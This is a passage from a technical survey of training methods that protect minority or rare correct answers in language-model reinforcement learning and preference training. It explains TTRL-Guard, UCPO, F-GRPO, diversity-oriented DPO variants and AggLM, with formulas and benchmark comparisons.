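In the middle row, the exchange turns a correct majority into a wrong one, while self-training would have kept it. If every pair of starting probabilities were equally common, these losses would exactly cancel the gains. The exchange changes the outcome only on questions where exactly one model starts with the right answer above 50%. It therefore helps on average only if, on most of those questions, that model's probability is further above 50% than the other model's is below it. A right answer that is in the minority in both models always loses.

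Real models differ enough to make the exchange useful. Before training, exactly one of two models from different families was right on 29% to 31% of problems, compared with 19% to 25% for two copies of the same model. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen and Llama models and gave one model in each pair reworded questions. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 0.8 to 3.4 points higher than with TTRL and 0.4 to 1.9 points higher than with true labels. The second gain is surprising because the models' labels are sometimes wrong. The reworded questions and chance differences between runs may have contributed.

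Training two models takes about twice as much compute as training one, so Yang and colleagues also trained both models in each pair with TTRL and compared votes of eight samples, four from each model. The pairs trained on each other's votes were still 2.0 to 3.1 points more accurate. They also avoided a late collapse that left TTRL about 22 points behind on MATH-500. These results measure accuracy and stability, but not how many rare correct answers survived.

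### Softening the vote

Lin and colleagues designed TTRL-Guard to preserve correct answers during the extinction window, the early period when they can still win votes. It needs no second model or outside check. It uses the flip rate, defined here as how often one question's majority answer has changed over recent steps.

While a question's flip rate is high, the method adds a small reward for any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, or 16 out of 64. The loss for the question becomes

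$$L=(1-b)\,L_{\text{majority}}+b\,L_{\text{minority}},$$

where b grows with the flip rate and returns to zero once the votes settle. If GRPO normalises the minority rewards as usual, their size cancels, and b alone sets the strength of the protection. A right answer with 10% of the votes gets no protection at all, while a wrong one with 30% does.

If a question's majority answer used to change often but one answer now dominates, the method also leaves that question out of the update with a fixed probability. It skips at most a quarter of the questions at any step. Skipping a question stops the model from reinforcing a false consensus, but it can't make the right answer more common again. The method can't distinguish a false consensus from a right answer that came to dominate in the same way, so it skips some questions the model has right.

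A third component gives less weight to updates on questions whose majority answer is unstable. The table compares average single-sample accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. CoVerRL trains a model to generate and check answers together, and SCOPE weights votes by the model's confidence in each reasoning step.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.3% | 36.3% | 19.3% |
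| TTRL | 24.1% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
| CoVerRL | 27.6% | 43.3% | 58.0% |
| SCOPE | 29.6% | 42.0% | 59.5% |
| TTRL with minority reward only | 27.6% | 44.1% | 59.5% |
| TTRL with skipped updates only | 26.8% | 43.6% | 59.0% |
| TTRL with reduced weights only | 27.1% | 44.6% | 58.6% |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2% | 45.5% | 59.7% |

TTRL-Guard improves on TTRL for all three models, though SCOPE slightly outperforms it on Llama. About two-thirds of TTRL-Guard's gain over TTRL on Qwen2.5-7B comes from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, or about two and a half more problems out of 30.

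The effect on individual problems matters more for minority answers. In this comparison, Llama got worse during training on 28.0% of MATH-500 problems, down from 60.2% with TTRL. However, it lost more on the problems where it still got worse, an average of 75 points instead of 63. Lin and colleagues report that the method works best when a model's starting accuracy is roughly 30% to 70%, and that settings tuned on one dataset may do harm on another. Choosing good settings would therefore probably require some labelled questions.

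### Paying more for rare correct answers

With an answer key, a developer can protect minority answers that are known to be right. The remaining problem is that common correct solutions crowd out rare ones, as described earlier. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), by Lochab and colleagues, changes the objective to

$$\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q),$$

where Z is the total probability of a correct response, q is how the policy divides that probability among the correct responses, and u is an equal division. The weight τ sets how strongly training favours equality. With the second term, the only optimum gives every correct response the same probability.

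In practice, UCPO redistributes the positive scores that GRPO gives to correct responses. If a group contains n of them, and response i has the share q̂_i of their combined probability, its part of the total is

$$w_i=\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}.$$

Suppose two correct responses have shares of 80% and 20%, and τ is 0.5. GRPO gives each half of the total positive score, while UCPO gives the common one 35% and the rare one 65%. Wrong responses get no positive score.

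UCPO's weights depend on the probability of a whole text, which is a poor guide to whether its method is unusual. Two long solutions that use the same method can differ in probability by a factor of thousands because of their wording or length. The formula would then give nearly all of the redistributed score to the less likely text. Still, UCPO increased the variety of the mathematics. The fraction of expressions in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem rose from 18.2% under GRPO to 21.5% under UCPO.

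Sinha and colleagues' inverse-probability scaling, the modified reward mentioned earlier, works on outcomes, such as distinct valid graphs, instead of texts. It divides each outcome's reward by its probability. If m outcomes are correct, outcome i earns 1/p_i and the average reward is m. Their equation for the ratio between two correct outcomes then becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=-m\,(p_i-p_j).$$

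Because of the minus sign, rarer outcomes gain probability until each of the m outcomes has probability 1/m. This works only for outcomes that appear in the samples, and it requires a program that can recognise when two responses have the same outcome.

F-GRPO, by Plyusov and colleagues, is simpler. If X of the N responses to a question are correct, it multiplies all their scores by

$$g=\left(1-\frac{X}{N}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

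When γ = 1, F-GRPO gives a group with seven correct responses out of eight a weight of 1/8, and a group with one correct response a weight of 7/8. The model therefore learns less from questions it already answers well, where common solutions tend to crowd out rare ones. F-GRPO doesn't favour rare solutions within a group.

With groups of eight, F-GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%, almost the same as the untrained model's 70.5%. Plyusov and colleagues also combined it with two other training algorithms, which raised the average from 69.3% to 72.5% with DAPO and from 73.2% to 76.8% with CISPO. They report that single-sample accuracy stayed the same or improved. Lochab and colleagues, who tested F-GRPO against UCPO, found that single-sample accuracy fell. The table gives their averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

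| Model | Measure | GRPO | F-GRPO | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | pass@1 | 41.75% | 39.08% | 39.71% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | pass@64 | 74.81% | 77.36% | 78.27% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | pass@1 | 47.38% | 46.66% | 47.62% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | pass@64 | 79.69% | 81.18% | 83.30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 | 34.05% | 31.80% | 33.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@64 | 68.37% | 71.60% | 73.19% |

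Compared with GRPO, UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points. Single-sample accuracy fell by two points on the smallest model and hardly at all on the other two. Lochab and colleagues give no figures for the untrained models, so it is unclear from the table whether UCPO kept the models' full original range of answers or only lost less of it than GRPO did.

None of these methods carries over safely to questions without an answer key. If a developer applied F-GRPO's weight to a majority vote, the weight would reduce the push towards a nearly unanimous answer but never reverse it. UCPO would be harmful there, because it would spread probability among different ways of reaching the majority's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

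### Keeping variety in preference training

Preference training lacks a test of correctness, so its protective methods aim at variety. Slocum and colleagues' variant of DPO, which did better than standard DPO on the hardest mathematics problems, starts by splitting the KL penalty. One part of the penalty rewards entropy, and the other rewards text that the reference model finds likely. Giving the parts separate weights, η and β, changes the optimum to

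$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\,\exp\big(r(y)/\eta\big).$$

With η = β, this is the usual formula. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, raising η to 1 lowers A's share from 98.3% to 60%.

The same change weakens the reference model's influence, because its probabilities are now raised to the power of 0.1. A response that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model counts as only about four times less likely. Filtering out incoherent text then depends largely on the reward model. A higher η also brings back mistakes along with minority opinions, which may explain why standard DPO did better on easier problems.

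Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, instead change how they choose training pairs. For each prompt, they sample a pool of responses and score them with a reward model. The chosen response is the most unusual of those with high scores, and the rejected response is the most ordinary of those with low scores. DPO then trains on these pairs as usual, which makes unusual responses with high scores more common. The quality threshold protects the quality of individual responses, but it also prevents an unusual response that most raters dislike from being chosen, even if it is right.

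Verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias, doesn't change the model's parameters. The user asks for several responses at once, with a probability for each, instead of asking for one response many times. A model that always gives the same explanation of a fault when asked for one may list two others when asked for three. This fits Dierking and colleagues' evidence that a narrowed model can keep knowledge it no longer uses by default. The response is longer, and the probabilities are stated confidences, which have the calibration problems described earlier. The list also doesn't identify which alternative is right.

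### Training a model to choose

A developer can also keep the sampled answers but replace the majority vote. In *The Majority Is Not Always Right* (2025), Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues train a model called AggLM to read several solutions to a problem and write a final one. That solution earns a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The training set includes problems where the majority answer is wrong, because a model trained only on correct majorities could earn full reward by copying the most common answer.

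AggLM takes the reasoning in each candidate solution as input, whereas a vote discards it. It can therefore pick a minority solution whose steps are sound or combine correct steps from several solutions. It is the only method here that learns directly from examples in which the minority answer is right and the majority answer is wrong. It needs an answer key only during training. Each use requires generating one more response, to a prompt long enough to hold all the candidates.

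To improve on majority voting, a selector must rarely overturn a correct majority. In Cai and colleagues' counts, small models produced about 5,400 correct majorities and 393 right answers that were outvoted. A selector that chose the right answer in 30% of the outvoted cases would gain 118 questions, but overturning 2.2% of the correct majorities would cancel that gain. On harder problems, where majorities are wrong more often, a selector could make more mistakes and still improve on majority voting.

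The order of training also matters, because AggLM can recover a minority solution only if the policy still produces it or enough correct steps to rebuild it. If a developer first trains the policy on majority votes until its samples agree, AggLM will receive several copies of one answer.
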